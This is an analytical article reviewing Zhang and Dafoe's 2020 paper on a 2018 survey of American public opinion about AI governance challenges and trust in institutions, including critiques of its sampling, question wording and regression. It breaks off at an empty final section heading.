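# Zhang and Dafoe's 2020 paper on US public opinion about AI governance

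## What did Zhang and Dafoe set out to measure, and how?

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, is a study of how Americans see the policy problems that artificial intelligence may bring and the institutions that might handle them. Its data come from an online survey of 2,000 adults in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe presented the paper in New York in February 2020 at AIES, a peer-reviewed conference on AI, ethics and society, and it appears on pages 187 to 193 of the proceedings. Respondents thought all 13 problems on the questionnaire were important, and had only low to moderate trust in the companies, governments and other bodies that would have to manage them.

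When the first results came out in January 2019, Zhang was a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Dafoe directed GovAI, which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. They designed the survey together, and Zhang analyzed the data and wrote the first draft of the paper. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work. GovAI also advised governments and companies on AI policy, so it had a stake in which problems got attention. Zhang said in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that some of the 13 problems in the survey, such as catastrophic failures of AI systems, concerned AI experts much more than the public. That is a reason to read the survey questions closely,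 and the paper prints them in full.

Zhang and Dafoe studied public opinion on AI because they expected it to shape AI policy, as they argue it has shaped US policy on immigration, trade, international conflict and climate change. In 2018 it had little influence over AI. Companies, governments and civil society groups were publishing dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles conflict. Making an algorithm's predictions more accurate, for instance, may mean treating the people it affects less equally. Turning such principles into rules makes these conflicts political, so voters' opinions begin to matter.

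Research on two older technologies suggested that trust would also matter. People who distrust the food industry tend to oppose genetically modified food, and people with little confidence in the nanotechnology industry's leaders tend to see nanotechnology as riskier. Zhang and Dafoe wanted to know whether trust worked the same way for AI.

Most earlier polls dealt with a single issue, such as autonomous weapons or facial recognition. A few were broader, including a 2017 survey for the European Union, but Zhang and Dafoe wanted to ask identically worded questions about every problem so that they could compare the answers.

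Zhang and Dafoe had already reported on the same 2,000 interviews in a much longer 2019 document, *Artificial Intelligence*. It covered general support for AI, attitudes to automation at work, an experiment on how people react to arguments about a US-China arms race, and forecasts of when machines will outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The 2020 paper is largely the 2019 report's chapter on governance, with a review of research on trust and a new statistical analysis added. Because both publications use the same survey, agreement between them is not replication. Zhang and Dafoe described their findings in 2019 as "more suggestive than conclusive", but left that warning out of the 2020 paper.

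### From a volunteer panel to a national sample

The polling company YouGov ran the survey between 6 and 14 June 2018. YouGov draws respondents from a panel of people who signed up to answer questionnaires online, so they are not a random sample of the population. To approximate one, the company uses sample matching. It starts with a representative sample of the country, in this case taken from the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau. Then it looks in its panel for people who resemble those in the sample in gender, age, race and education. YouGov interviewed 2,387 panel members and used matching to reduce these to a final sample of 2,000.

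Zhang and Dafoe write that YouGov "drew a random sample from the U.S. adult population". That sample consists of census records, and the people who answered the questions stand in for the people in those records.

Matching leaves some imbalance, which weighting reduces by counting some respondents as a little more than one person and others as a little less. YouGov first pooled the respondents with the census sample and used a logistic regression to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the census sample, given their age, gender, race, education and region. It sorted people into ten bands by that estimate and adjusted the weights so that each band had its proper share. It then adjusted the weights for 2016 presidential vote and for every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. These combinations form 128 cells, which average fewer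 than 16 respondents each.

Weighting changed the results little. Zhang and Dafoe print weighted and unweighted figures side by side in the 2019 report, and they seldom differ by much more than a percentage point. The share who "somewhat support" developing AI, for example, is 28.36 percent with weights and 28.65 percent without. The Center for the Governance of AI has put the data and analysis code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can try other weights.

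Zhang and Dafoe also pre-registered their analysis, meaning they filed a public plan of their calculations before analyzing the data. A researcher with a big data set can nearly always find some "significant" pattern by trying enough combinations, and a public plan makes this harder to do and easier to spot. The plan covered nearly everything in the 2020 paper. The exception is the regression that tests whether people who trust institutions more are also more in favor of developing AI. Zhang and Dafoe label it exploratory, although they list its result among the main findings in their introduction.

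### Five items each, and what that costs

The questionnaire had 13 governance challenges, with three questions about each, and two long lists of institutions. That was too much for anyone to answer attentively, so each respondent got five randomly chosen challenges in random order. After reading a short paragraph on a challenge, the respondent estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. The seven answer choices ranged from "very unlikely: less than 5% chance" to "very likely: more than 95% chance", and Zhang and Dafoe treated each as the midpoint of its range in their analysis. Respondents also rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage the challenge carefully, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

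To measure trust, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents how much confidence they had in an institution to *develop* AI in the public's best interests and, separately, how much they had in it to *manage* AI's development and use. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen institutions on each question, again from 0 to 3. Respondents could see a short explanation of less familiar names, such as the physics laboratory CERN, by moving the mouse over them.

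Random assignment makes the comparisons fair. The people who rated data privacy differ only by chance from those who rated autonomous weapons. The cost is precision, because each item has far fewer than 2,000 ratings behind it. With 2,000 people and five challenges each there are 10,000 ratings, and dividing by 13 gives about 769 per challenge. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a percentage *p* based on *n* answers is

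1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 769 comes to 3.5 percentage points. The 2019 report lists the actual number of ratings for every item, so the same sum is possible for each part of the survey:

| Part of the survey | Items on the list | Ratings per item | Average | Margin near 50%, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance challenges | 13 | 738 to 807 | 769 | ±3.5 points |
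| Trust to develop AI | 15 | 597 to 730 | 667 | ±3.8 points |
| Trust to manage AI | 13 | 713 to 827 | 769 | ±3.5 points |
| A question put to everyone | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |

Weighting widens these margins, though apparently not by much. Zhang and Dafoe give margins of 0.06 to 0.08 for average trust scores on the four-point scale. These are about 5% wider than the unweighted answers would imply, as far as one can tell from rounded figures.

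The difference between two challenges is less certain than either figure alone, because both have a margin of error. Two percentages near 50 need to be about five points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so small gaps in the ranking of 13 challenges mean little. (Around 256 people will have rated any given pair, which makes the comparison slightly more precise.) Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. The sample included 176 people aged 73 or older and 195 with a degree in computer science or engineering, so only about 70 people in either group rated any one challenge, and the margin of error grows to 11 or 12 points. Pooling all 13 challenges helps, but one person's five ratings are not independent, so Zhang and Dafoe cluster their standard errors by respondent.

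The table differs from the 2020 paper on one point. Zhang and Dafoe write that respondents rated five institutions out of 15 on both trust questions, but their appendix lists only 13 for "manage". The 2019 report has the same discrepancy between its text and its questionnaire. The correct number is 13, because the ratings for those institutions add up to exactly 10,000, or five from each of 2,000 people, which leaves none for any other institution. The error doesn't affect the results. If anything, each "manage" score is a little more precise than a reader would calculate from the paper's figure of 15.

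The list of actors that respondents rated on trust to develop AI only partly overlaps with the list for managing it. Seven entries appear on both: CERN-type research organizations, tech companies in general, and Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. The US military and university researchers appear only under "develop", while the federal government and the United Nations appear only under "manage". The survey therefore cannot show whether Americans would trust the military to manage AI, because respondents were not asked about that.

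Between 11 and 15 percent of respondents answered "don't know" when rating the importance of a challenge, and about one in five did when asked about the less familiar institutions. When calculating averages, Zhang and Dafoe replaced these answers with the overall mean. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but it pulls each item's average toward that mean. Among people who did rate Facebook as a developer of AI, the average is about 0.79, while the published figure is 0.85. The replacement also makes the margins of error somewhat too small, because the identical values add no information. The percentages count "don't know" answers in the total, so an obscure institution can have a low share of respondents who express confidence in it even if few people distrust it.

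### What the panel leaves out

The margins above cover only random sampling error. They are valid only if, after matching and weighting, panel members think like other Americans of the same age, sex, race, education, region and vote. An online panel excludes people who never go online and includes few who dislike answering strangers' questions. Matching can supply the right number of 60-year-old women without college degrees, but the women who joined a survey panel may still differ from those who never would.

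People who join a survey panel may be more comfortable with computers than the general public, which matters more in a survey about AI than in most polls. None of the weighting variables measures familiarity with technology, and about 36 percent of the weighted sample reported a computer science course, a technical degree or programming experience. Support for AI was higher among people with that experience, so if panel members are more comfortable with computers, the survey probably overstates public support. The weights also don't correct for general trust in institutions, which could affect who joins a panel.

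Online respondents also vary in how much attention they pay. Half finished within 13 minutes, but the mean time was 105 minutes, presumably because some people left the page open and came back later. Zhang and Dafoe found that unusually fast and unusually slow respondents were more likely to skip obvious answers. Only 68 percent of those asked which technologies use robotics ticked industrial robots. The studies Zhang and Dafoe cite disagree on whether online surveys draw more "don't know" answers than telephone surveys.

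The survey opened with five global risks, drawn at random from 15, so about a third of the sample had considered large-scale cyber attacks before reaching any question about AI. Because the risks were assigned at random, the public data could be used to check whether this affected later answers. Before giving their views on AI, everyone also read a definition of it and five examples of its uses, from a list of 14 that included blocking spam, playing computer games and detecting plagiarism in essays. The list did not include chatbots, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, more than four years after the last interview. The questionnaire presented OpenAI as a non-profit that most people would need explained to them.

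## Which AI problems did Americans think likely and important?

In June 2018, 82 percent of Americans agreed that AI or robots "require careful management". Zhang and Dafoe took this question from a 2017 Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Union, in which 88 percent of EU residents agreed. Agreement was lower than in the United States only in Romania and Hungary. The whole gap between the US and the EU comes from people who answered "don't know", who were 12 percent of Americans and 5 percent of EU residents. Among people who gave an opinion, about 93 percent agreed in both places.

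Each American respondent saw one of three versions of the statement that the technology needs careful management, about AI, robots or both. Agreement was 84 percent for AI alone and about 82 percent for the other two, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang quotes the 84 percent in *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*, a 2019 Brookings policy brief, so both figures are cited for the same survey. European opinion has hardly changed since. In the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 84 percent also favored careful management, though that question was about privacy and transparency at work.

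The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify who would do the managing, under what rules or at what cost, and few people would favor careless management.

### The 13 challenges and their scores

The questions about governance challenges are more specific. For likelihood, Zhang and Dafoe averaged the midpoints of the seven answer bands, which are 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 and 97.5 percent. For bias in hiring, the shares of respondents choosing each band, from least to most likely, were 2.57, 6.07, 10.86, 22.27, 23.34, 12.39 and 9.86 percent. These add up to 87.36, because the others didn't know or skipped the question. The average is

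(2.57 × 2.5 + 6.07 × 12.5 + 10.86 × 30 + 22.27 × 50 + 23.34 × 70 + 12.39 × 87.5 + 9.86 × 97.5) / 87.36 = 59.5.

The published score is 59.8, which is what one gets by filling in the missing answers with the overall mean of about 61.6.

A score near 60 does not mean that most people expected trouble, since only 46 percent of respondents put the chance of hiring bias above 60 percent. The absolute levels are also doubtful, and comparisons between challenges are safer. Earlier in the survey, respondents had used similar bands to rate the likelihood of 15 global risks, such as food crises and wars between major countries, and their answers implied that about eight would happen within a decade. In *General attitudes toward AI*, the chapter of the 2019 report on that question, Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have drifted toward the middle of the scale, and they warn against reading the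 likelihoods literally.

The table gives the average likelihoods, the average importance on the scale from 0 to 3, and the share of respondents who chose "very important".

| Challenge | In plain words | Likely in US (%) | Likely worldwide (%) | Importance (0–3) | "Very important" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Governments, companies and employers using AI to watch people | 69.0 | 71 | 2.56 | 59 |
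| Digital manipulation | AI spreading fake or harmful content online | 68.6 | 71 | 2.53 | 58 |
| Data privacy | Misuse of the personal data that AI learns from | 66.9 | 69 | 2.62 | 64 |
| Cyber attacks | AI helping hackers steal data or shut down power grids | 66.2 | 69 | 2.59 | 62 |
| Technological unemployment | A decent living for people who lose jobs to automation | 62.3 | 65 | 2.50 | 54 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Safety of self-driving cars and trucks | 61.8 | 61 | 2.56 | 59 |
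| Disease diagnosis | Wrong or unexplained diagnoses by AI | 60.4 | 63 | 2.52 | 56 |
| Value alignment | AI acting against its users' values | 60.4 | 64 | 2.55 | 56 |
| US-China arms race | Both countries rushing out military AI they can't control | 60.3 | 63 | 2.52 | 56 |
| Hiring bias | Unfair or unexplained hiring decisions by AI | 59.8 | 62 | 2.54 | 57 |
| Criminal justice bias | The same problem in sentencing and parole | 55.6 | 58 | 2.53 | 56 |
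| Critical AI systems failure | Accidents that could kill at least 10% of humanity | 55.2 | 58 | 2.47 | 53 |
| Autonomous weapons | Military robots that attack without human control | 54.7 | 62 | 2.58 | 58 |

Zhang and Dafoe sort the challenges into three tiers. Americans gave surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks an average likelihood of 67.7 percent. The next six challenges in the table average 60.8 percent, and criminal justice bias and critical AI systems failure are about 5 points below that. Zhang and Dafoe do not include autonomous weapons in any tier, although its US score is the lowest.

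A gap of about three points between two of these averages is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps between tiers are about four points, so the tiers probably reflect real differences. Challenges within a tier differ by less than three points, so their order could be due to chance.

Zhang and Dafoe point out that the top four problems were all prominent in the news at the time. Nearly anyone who uses the internet could also run into them. Far fewer people face a sentencing or parole decision, which may be why criminal justice bias scored four points below hiring bias, although respondents read almost the same paragraph about each.

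Respondents rated the 13 challenges about equally important. Scores range from 2.47 to 2.62 on a three-point scale, and at least 74 percent of respondents called each challenge somewhat or very important. Zhang and Dafoe plot the scores on an axis that runs only from 2.45 to 2.65, which makes the differences look large. Data privacy and cyber attacks score slightly higher than the other challenges, and critical AI systems failure scores slightly lower. The other ten lie between 2.50 and 2.58, and the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 0.08, so their order could be noise.

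To find the top priorities, Zhang and Dafoe multiply likelihood by importance. They describe this as giving the two equal weight, but the highest likelihood score is 26 percent above the lowest, while the highest importance score is only 6 percent above the lowest. The ranking therefore depends mainly on likelihood. Digital manipulation is in the top four despite a slightly below-average importance score, and autonomous weapons come eleventh although they rank third in importance.

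Respondents thought 12 of the 13 challenges more likely to affect large numbers of people around the world than in the United States. For 11 of them, the difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The difference for data privacy (1.7 points) is just short of significant, and respondents thought autonomous vehicles slightly more likely to affect large numbers of people in the United States. Some gap is logical, because anything that affects large numbers of Americans also affects large numbers of people worldwide. Most of the gaps are between 2 and 4 points. The gap for autonomous weapons is 7.6 points, which moves them from last place in the US ranking to the middle group worldwide. Americans may have expected such weapons to be a danger mainly on foreign battlefields, but the survey had no question about that.

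### Why did a catastrophe score below value alignment?

Respondents gave the lowest average importance score, 2.47, to the worst event on the list. This was the failure of AI systems in the military, power grids or hospital networks, which they were told could kill a tenth of humanity. Value alignment scored 2.55, although its only example of harm was an AI system "physically harming people". Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people weighted importance by probability, so a terrible event counted for less if they thought it unlikely.

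The likelihood scores don't explain the importance rankings well. Respondents gave critical failures a 55 percent chance of affecting large numbers of Americans, and value alignment 60 percent. If importance were simply harm multiplied by probability, critical failures could rank below value alignment only if they were less than 10 percent worse than misaligned AI. Respondents also thought autonomous weapons were the least likely problem in the United States but the third most important. Across all 13 challenges, the correlation between US likelihood and importance is about 0.42, which is positive but could easily be chance with so few data points.

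The explanation might still work if the 55 percent does not refer to the deaths. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that "this AI governance challenge" would affect large numbers of people, so someone could have answered with a long power cut in mind and thought the death toll far-fetched. Answers about global risks at the start of the survey also suggest this. Respondents put the chance that AI would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years at 45 percent, but rated critical AI systems failure 58 percent likely worldwide. Killing a tenth of humanity is one way of seriously harming that many people, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents either had something milder in mind when they rated critical failures, such as power cuts, which would explain the low importance score, or they paid little attention to the numbers.

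The headings may also have affected people's answers. "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" is so broad that someone who read only the heading would probably call it very important. The other heading was "Prevent critical AI systems failures", and the death toll came at the very end of its paragraph.

The gap between the two challenges needs less explanation than it seems to, though. Among people who gave a rating, it is 0.09, barely more than its margin of error, and Zhang and Dafoe picked this pair from 78 possible pairs after seeing the results. It is more surprising that the prospect of more than 700 million deaths did not score far above everything else. This is partly because over half of respondents gave each challenge the top mark, and the scale gave them no way to rate one very important problem much higher than another.

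Everyone who rated critical failures rated both their likelihood and their importance, so a direct test is possible. If Zhang and Dafoe are right, the people who thought such failures unlikely should also have rated them less important. Zhang and Dafoe do not report whether this happened, but the archived data could be used to check.

### Differences by age and computing background

Importance ratings varied much more among respondents than among challenges. Zhang and Dafoe report that 85 percent of respondents aged 73 and over considered the challenges very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. They give these figures for "each" challenge, but a single pair of round numbers must be a summary of 13 different results.

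Zhang and Dafoe also ran a regression, which estimates how importance ratings vary with one trait while holding the others constant. Compared with people under 38, those aged 54 to 72 gave ratings 0.35 points higher, and those aged 73 or more gave ratings 0.44 points higher. People with a computer science or engineering degree gave ratings 0.35 points lower than people without one. Each of these gaps is more than twice the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the 13 challenges.

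Zhang and Dafoe allowed the effect of each trait to vary by challenge. With the usual coding, a trait's main coefficient in such a model applies only to the baseline challenge, which here is hiring bias, so 0.44 is the age gap for that challenge alone. Zhang and Dafoe left out 228 coefficients for lack of space, including the adjustments for the other 12 challenges. The age pattern is probably still general, since they found that older people were more likely to choose "very important" for nearly every challenge.

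In the text, Zhang and Dafoe also name "CS or programming experience" as one of the stronger predictors, but its printed coefficient for hiring bias is −0.01, with a standard error of 0.07. Experience could matter more for other challenges, but they more likely meant the computing degree, which has a large coefficient and which they discuss in the same section.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that these differences could explain who supports AI: older people consider the problems more serious and are less keen on developing the technology, while people with computing degrees consider them less serious and are keener. Other groups don't follow this pattern. College graduates rated the problems 0.15 points more important than people with no more than a high school education did, yet 57 percent of graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29 percent of the less educated group. Men and women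 gave almost the same importance ratings, but 47 percent of men and only 35 percent of women supported developing AI. People with programming experience were more supportive of AI and, at least about hiring bias, no less concerned. Worry about these 13 problems may be part of why people oppose AI, but it can't be the main difference between supporters and opponents.

### Problems with the wording

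Eight of the 13 descriptions include "some worry" or "one potential fear", so respondents learned that others were concerned just before giving their own view. For digital manipulation and cyber attacks, both in the top tier, Zhang and Dafoe presented the danger as fact, writing that bots "have been used" to spread false stories and that computer scientists "have shown" that AI can launch effective attacks. Only the texts on hiring, criminal justice and autonomous weapons mention a possible benefit. The criminal justice text, which is about sentencing and parole, also has a copying error, saying that AI might make "less biased hiring decisions" than humans.

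One heading includes a policy to "ban" lethal autonomous weapons, and another a policy to "guarantee" a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation. A respondent who feared the weapons but opposed a ban had no obvious way to answer. Neither did one who expected mass unemployment but disliked guaranteed incomes, which might be why technological unemployment came fifth in likelihood and only twelfth in importance. The likelihood question is also confusing for these two headings, because it isn't clear whether the problem or the policy is what might affect large numbers of people.

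Seventy-eight percent of respondents rated the item on banning autonomous weapons somewhat or very important, but this doesn't mean that 78 percent supported a ban. In her Brookings brief, Zhang cites a 2019 poll by Ipsos and Human Rights Watch in which only a slim majority of Americans opposed using fully autonomous weapons in war.

The survey also let respondents rate all five of their challenges as very important. Making them rank the five, or divide a fixed budget among them, would have shown much more about their priorities.

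The ten-year forecasts end in June 2028, but nobody will be able to score them for accuracy because Zhang and Dafoe did not define "large numbers of people" or say what counts as an impact. One could argue that data privacy problems had already affected large numbers of people before the survey began.

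## Whom did Americans trust with AI, and did trust predict support for it?

In their introduction, Zhang and Dafoe merge the answers to their two trust questions, on developing AI and on managing it, into a single ranking, with university researchers and the US military at the top. Respondents rated these two only as developers, so the ranking doesn't show that Americans wanted scientists or generals to oversee AI.

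### Confidence in institutions to develop AI

The percentages below come from the 2019 report, and the averages come from *Appendix C*, the Center for the Governance of AI's statistical supplement. "Confident" combines the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount". Nearly everyone not counted in the three percentage columns answered "not too much".

| Developer | Confident (%) | No confidence (%) | Don't know (%) | Average (0–3) |
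|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | 13 | 15 | 1.56 |
| US military | 49 | 14 | 12 | 1.56 |
| Tech companies | 44 | 15 | 12 | 1.44 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 18 | 11 | 1.40 |
| International research organization (e.g. CERN) | 41 | 17 | 19 | 1.42 |
| Amazon | 40 | 22 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Non-profit (e.g. OpenAI) | 40 | 14 | 23 | 1.44 |
| Google | 39 | 22 | 13 | 1.34 |
| National Security Agency | 38 | 23 | 13 | 1.28 |
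| Apple | 37 | 22 | 14 | 1.29 |
| FBI | 35 | 27 | 12 | 1.21 |
| CIA | 35 | 26 | 13 | 1.21 |
| NATO | 30 | 23 | 21 | 1.17 |
| US civilian government | 30 | 24 | 14 | 1.16 |
| Facebook | 19 | 41 | 13 | 0.85 |

Zhang and Dafoe write that most Americans lacked confidence in every institution except university researchers. But 50.15 percent had confidence in university researchers, with a margin of error of nearly four points, so the exception could easily be due to chance. University researchers and the military were effectively tied.

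The order probably reflects largely what people already thought of these institutions. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 Pew survey in which an overwhelming majority trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73 percent had little or no confidence in elected officials.

"Don't know" answers lower the percentages for the less familiar institutions. Among people who gave a rating, 52 percent were confident in the non-profit and 51 percent in the research organization, about the same as for tech companies. Only 14 percent of all respondents had no confidence in the non-profit, one of the lowest figures in the table.

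The non-profit's 40 percent doesn't really measure trust in OpenAI, because the questionnaire named OpenAI only as an example of "a non-profit AI research organization". The pop-up explanation also said that it "seeks to develop safe AI", while the explanations of NATO and CERN contained no such praise. In March 2019, nine months after the survey, OpenAI announced that it was becoming a "capped-profit" company to attract investment, so the 40 percent can't serve as a baseline for trust in OpenAI as a business.

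Facebook was the least trusted organization by a wide margin. Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey shortly after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress about the scandal in April 2018, and Cambridge Analytica announced its closure on 2 May, five weeks before the first interviews.

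But Zhang and Dafoe had run a pilot before the scandal, in July 2017, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Facebook already scored substantially below the other institutions, both for developing AI and for regulating it. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample, and the 2020 paper doesn't report the pilot's scores. The pilot is good evidence that people distrusted Facebook before 2018, but it can't show how much the scandal added to that distrust.

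### Confidence in institutions to manage AI

No institution had the confidence of a majority to manage AI.

| Manager | Confident (%) | No confidence (%) | Don't know (%) | Average (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies | 42 | 20 | 13 | 1.33 |
| Partnership on AI | 39 | 16 | 19 | 1.35 |
| Scientific organization (e.g. AAAI) | 38 | 15 | 21 | 1.35 |
| Microsoft | 38 | 24 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Intergovernmental research organization (e.g. CERN) | 37 | 20 | 18 | 1.27 |
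| Amazon | 35 | 25 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Apple | 33 | 24 | 14 | 1.20 |
| Google | 33 | 25 | 14 | 1.20 |
| United Nations | 29 | 32 | 13 | 1.06 |
| International organizations | 28 | 27 | 15 | 1.10 |
| US federal government | 27 | 32 | 13 | 1.05 |
| US state governments | 27 | 30 | 12 | 1.05 |
| Facebook | 21 | 37 | 13 | 0.91 |

In the paper's text, Zhang and Dafoe report that 41 percent of Americans trusted tech companies with AI and 26 percent trusted the federal government. The answers in their 2019 tables add up to 41.8 and 27.1 percent. Either way, the gap is about 15 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

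However, the lead of "tech companies" over the federal government depends a good deal on that phrase. Every company rated by name scored lower than the general category, and Facebook scored lower than the federal government. The five companies average 1.16, so their lead over the federal government is 0.11 points, compared with 0.28 for "tech companies". People may think of different firms when they read the general phrase, or they may have specific complaints about Google and Apple that the phrase doesn't bring to mind.

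Zhang and Dafoe also conclude that Americans trust non-governmental organizations "(e.g., OpenAI)" more than governments to manage AI. OpenAI is the wrong example because it appeared only on the list of developers. The evidence for their conclusion comes from the results for AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include tech companies, academics and civil society groups.

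Respondents rated institutions one at a time rather than choosing between them, so these results don't show that they preferred to let companies regulate themselves. In a 2018 Brookings poll that Zhang and Dafoe cite, people were asked to choose who "should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed", and half either didn't know or refused to answer.

Six of the seven institutions on both lists scored lower as managers than as developers, by 0.12 points on average. (Facebook scored slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error.) This is another reason not to merge the lists, since it would put institutions rated only as managers at a slight disadvantage. University researchers would still come first if they lost 0.12 points, but applying the average drop to them is a guess. It is an even weaker guess for the military, because someone can trust the army to build good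 equipment without wanting it to oversee hospitals' use of AI.

### How AI researchers answered

AI researchers trusted the military much less than the public did. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences on machine learning, in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey.

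| Institution | Researchers | Public: develop | Public: manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organization (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | – | 1.35 |
| Research organization (e.g. CERN) | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | – | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
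| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Researchers and the public answered different questions. Researchers were asked to suppose that each organization could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", which combines developing and managing, and they answered on a slider instead of choosing one of four options. Each organization also got only about 100 ratings, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. The gaps for the military and the UN are much too large for the small number of ratings to matter.

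The figure for the US military comes from 56 researchers working in the United States, so it doesn't reflect foreigners' distrust of another country's army. Foreigners don't explain the UN's high score either, because researchers who took their first degree in the United States gave it 1.73, although there were only 22 of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the public's rating of the military reflects its general standing, and cite a survey in which 83 percent of US adults had confidence in it to act in the public interest. Researchers had more specific things in mind, such as Project Maven, Google's image-recognition work for the Pentagon. More than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the project in 2018, and 59 percent of the researchers supported Google's decision not to renew the contract.

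Facebook came last among the American companies in both groups. To compare the companies, Zhang and colleagues average the public's two scores for each one, but the calculation contains an error. They give Facebook's average as 0.78, which is lower than both of its scores, so the separate scores in the table above are safer to use.

### Did trust predict support for developing AI?

In June 2018, 41 percent of Americans supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent were neutral, and 10 percent didn't know. More people supported AI than had confidence in the federal government to manage it, but these totals don't show whether the supporters were the people who trusted institutions.

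Research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology gave Zhang and Dafoe good reason to expect that trust would predict support for AI, which is at least as hard for a layperson to assess. Few shoppers can judge whether a modified tomato is safe, so they rely on the scientists who developed it, the companies that sell it and the agencies that approve it. People who trust scientists and regulators are more accepting of such food, while those who trust environmental watchdogs but not the industry are less accepting. Similarly, people who doubt that government agencies will protect them see greater risks in nanotechnology, and consumers who distrust the food industry are more reluctant to buy food made or packaged with it.

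Zhang and Dafoe report that trust did not predict support for AI. They measured support on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) and sorted the institutions into four types: corporate, international, US government and "others", which includes universities and non-profits. They ran one regression for each trust question, controlling for demographics and comparing the first three types with "others".

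| Type of institution | Develop: coefficient (standard error) | *p* | Manage: coefficient (standard error) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | −0.02 (0.03) | 0.596 | −0.03 (0.02) | 0.271 |
| International | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.830 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.517 |
| US government | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.799 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.449 |
| Intercept | 0.26 (0.03) | <0.001 | 0.26 (0.03) | <0.001 |

All six coefficients are close to zero, and none is statistically significant. But it isn't clear that they measure trust at all.

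### What the regression seems to test

Each regression has 10,000 rows, five for every respondent, with one row for each institution that the person rated. Support for AI is the same in all five rows, because everyone answered that question only once. Besides the intercept, the model has 79 terms. Zhang and Dafoe list 19 demographic variables, and the tables have three terms for type of institution. If the model also includes every combination of the two, that makes

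19 + 3 + (19 × 3) = 79.

This leaves no term for a separate trust score. Zhang and Dafoe used the same structure in their regression for the importance of the 13 governance challenges, which has 19 + 12 + (19 × 12) = 259 terms. The 12 terms in that model only indicate which challenge a respondent was rating. The three terms here may likewise indicate only whether a row is about a company, an international body or a government institution.

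In that case the coefficients would be near zero however strongly trust and support were related. The corporate coefficient would be the average support for AI in rows about companies minus the average in rows about "others", after adjusting for demographics. Since respondents got their institutions at random, those averages can differ only by chance. Even if everyone who trusted Google strongly supported AI and everyone who distrusted it strongly opposed AI, the people rating Google would still be a random mix of supporters and opponents, like the people rating universities.

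Three details fit this interpretation. A reference group makes sense for a list of categories, whereas trust scores for four types of institution would normally give four coefficients. The intercept of 0.26 is close to the average support in the whole sample, which the Center for the Governance of AI gives as 0.25. With 2,000 people, this spread of opinion and this random assignment, a model containing only the types should have standard errors of roughly 0.025 to 0.034, close to the printed values of 0.02 or 0.03. The intercept and standard errors are weak evidence, though, because a model that included trust scores could produce similar numbers if those scores had no effect.

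However, Zhang and Dafoe describe the tables as using "respondents' trust in different types of actors", and they may have done so. Each term could hold the respondent's trust score in rows about that type of actor and zero in all other rows, which would also give 79 terms. The result would then be informative, because the 95 percent confidence intervals reach no higher than about 0.08 per point of trust. Going from no confidence to a great deal of it would raise support by at most a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, less than the gap of about a third of a point between people with and without programming experience. There would still be no coefficient for trust in universities, which Americans trusted most along with the military.

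It seems more likely that the terms record only types, but this is an inference from the printed tables and not an established criticism of the paper. The regression code would settle this. The natural place to look for the code is the Harvard Dataverse, where Zhang and Dafoe keep the paper's appendix under the label BREC5M.

The public survey data could also be used to test directly, for each institution, whether the 600 to 800 people who rated it were more supportive of AI if they had more confidence in it. Until someone does this, the claim that trust did not predict support is best treated as untested in this survey. Such a result would be surprising, because it would mean that people who thought tech companies would build AI in the public's interest were no more supportive of AI than people who thought the opposite.

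### Later evidence

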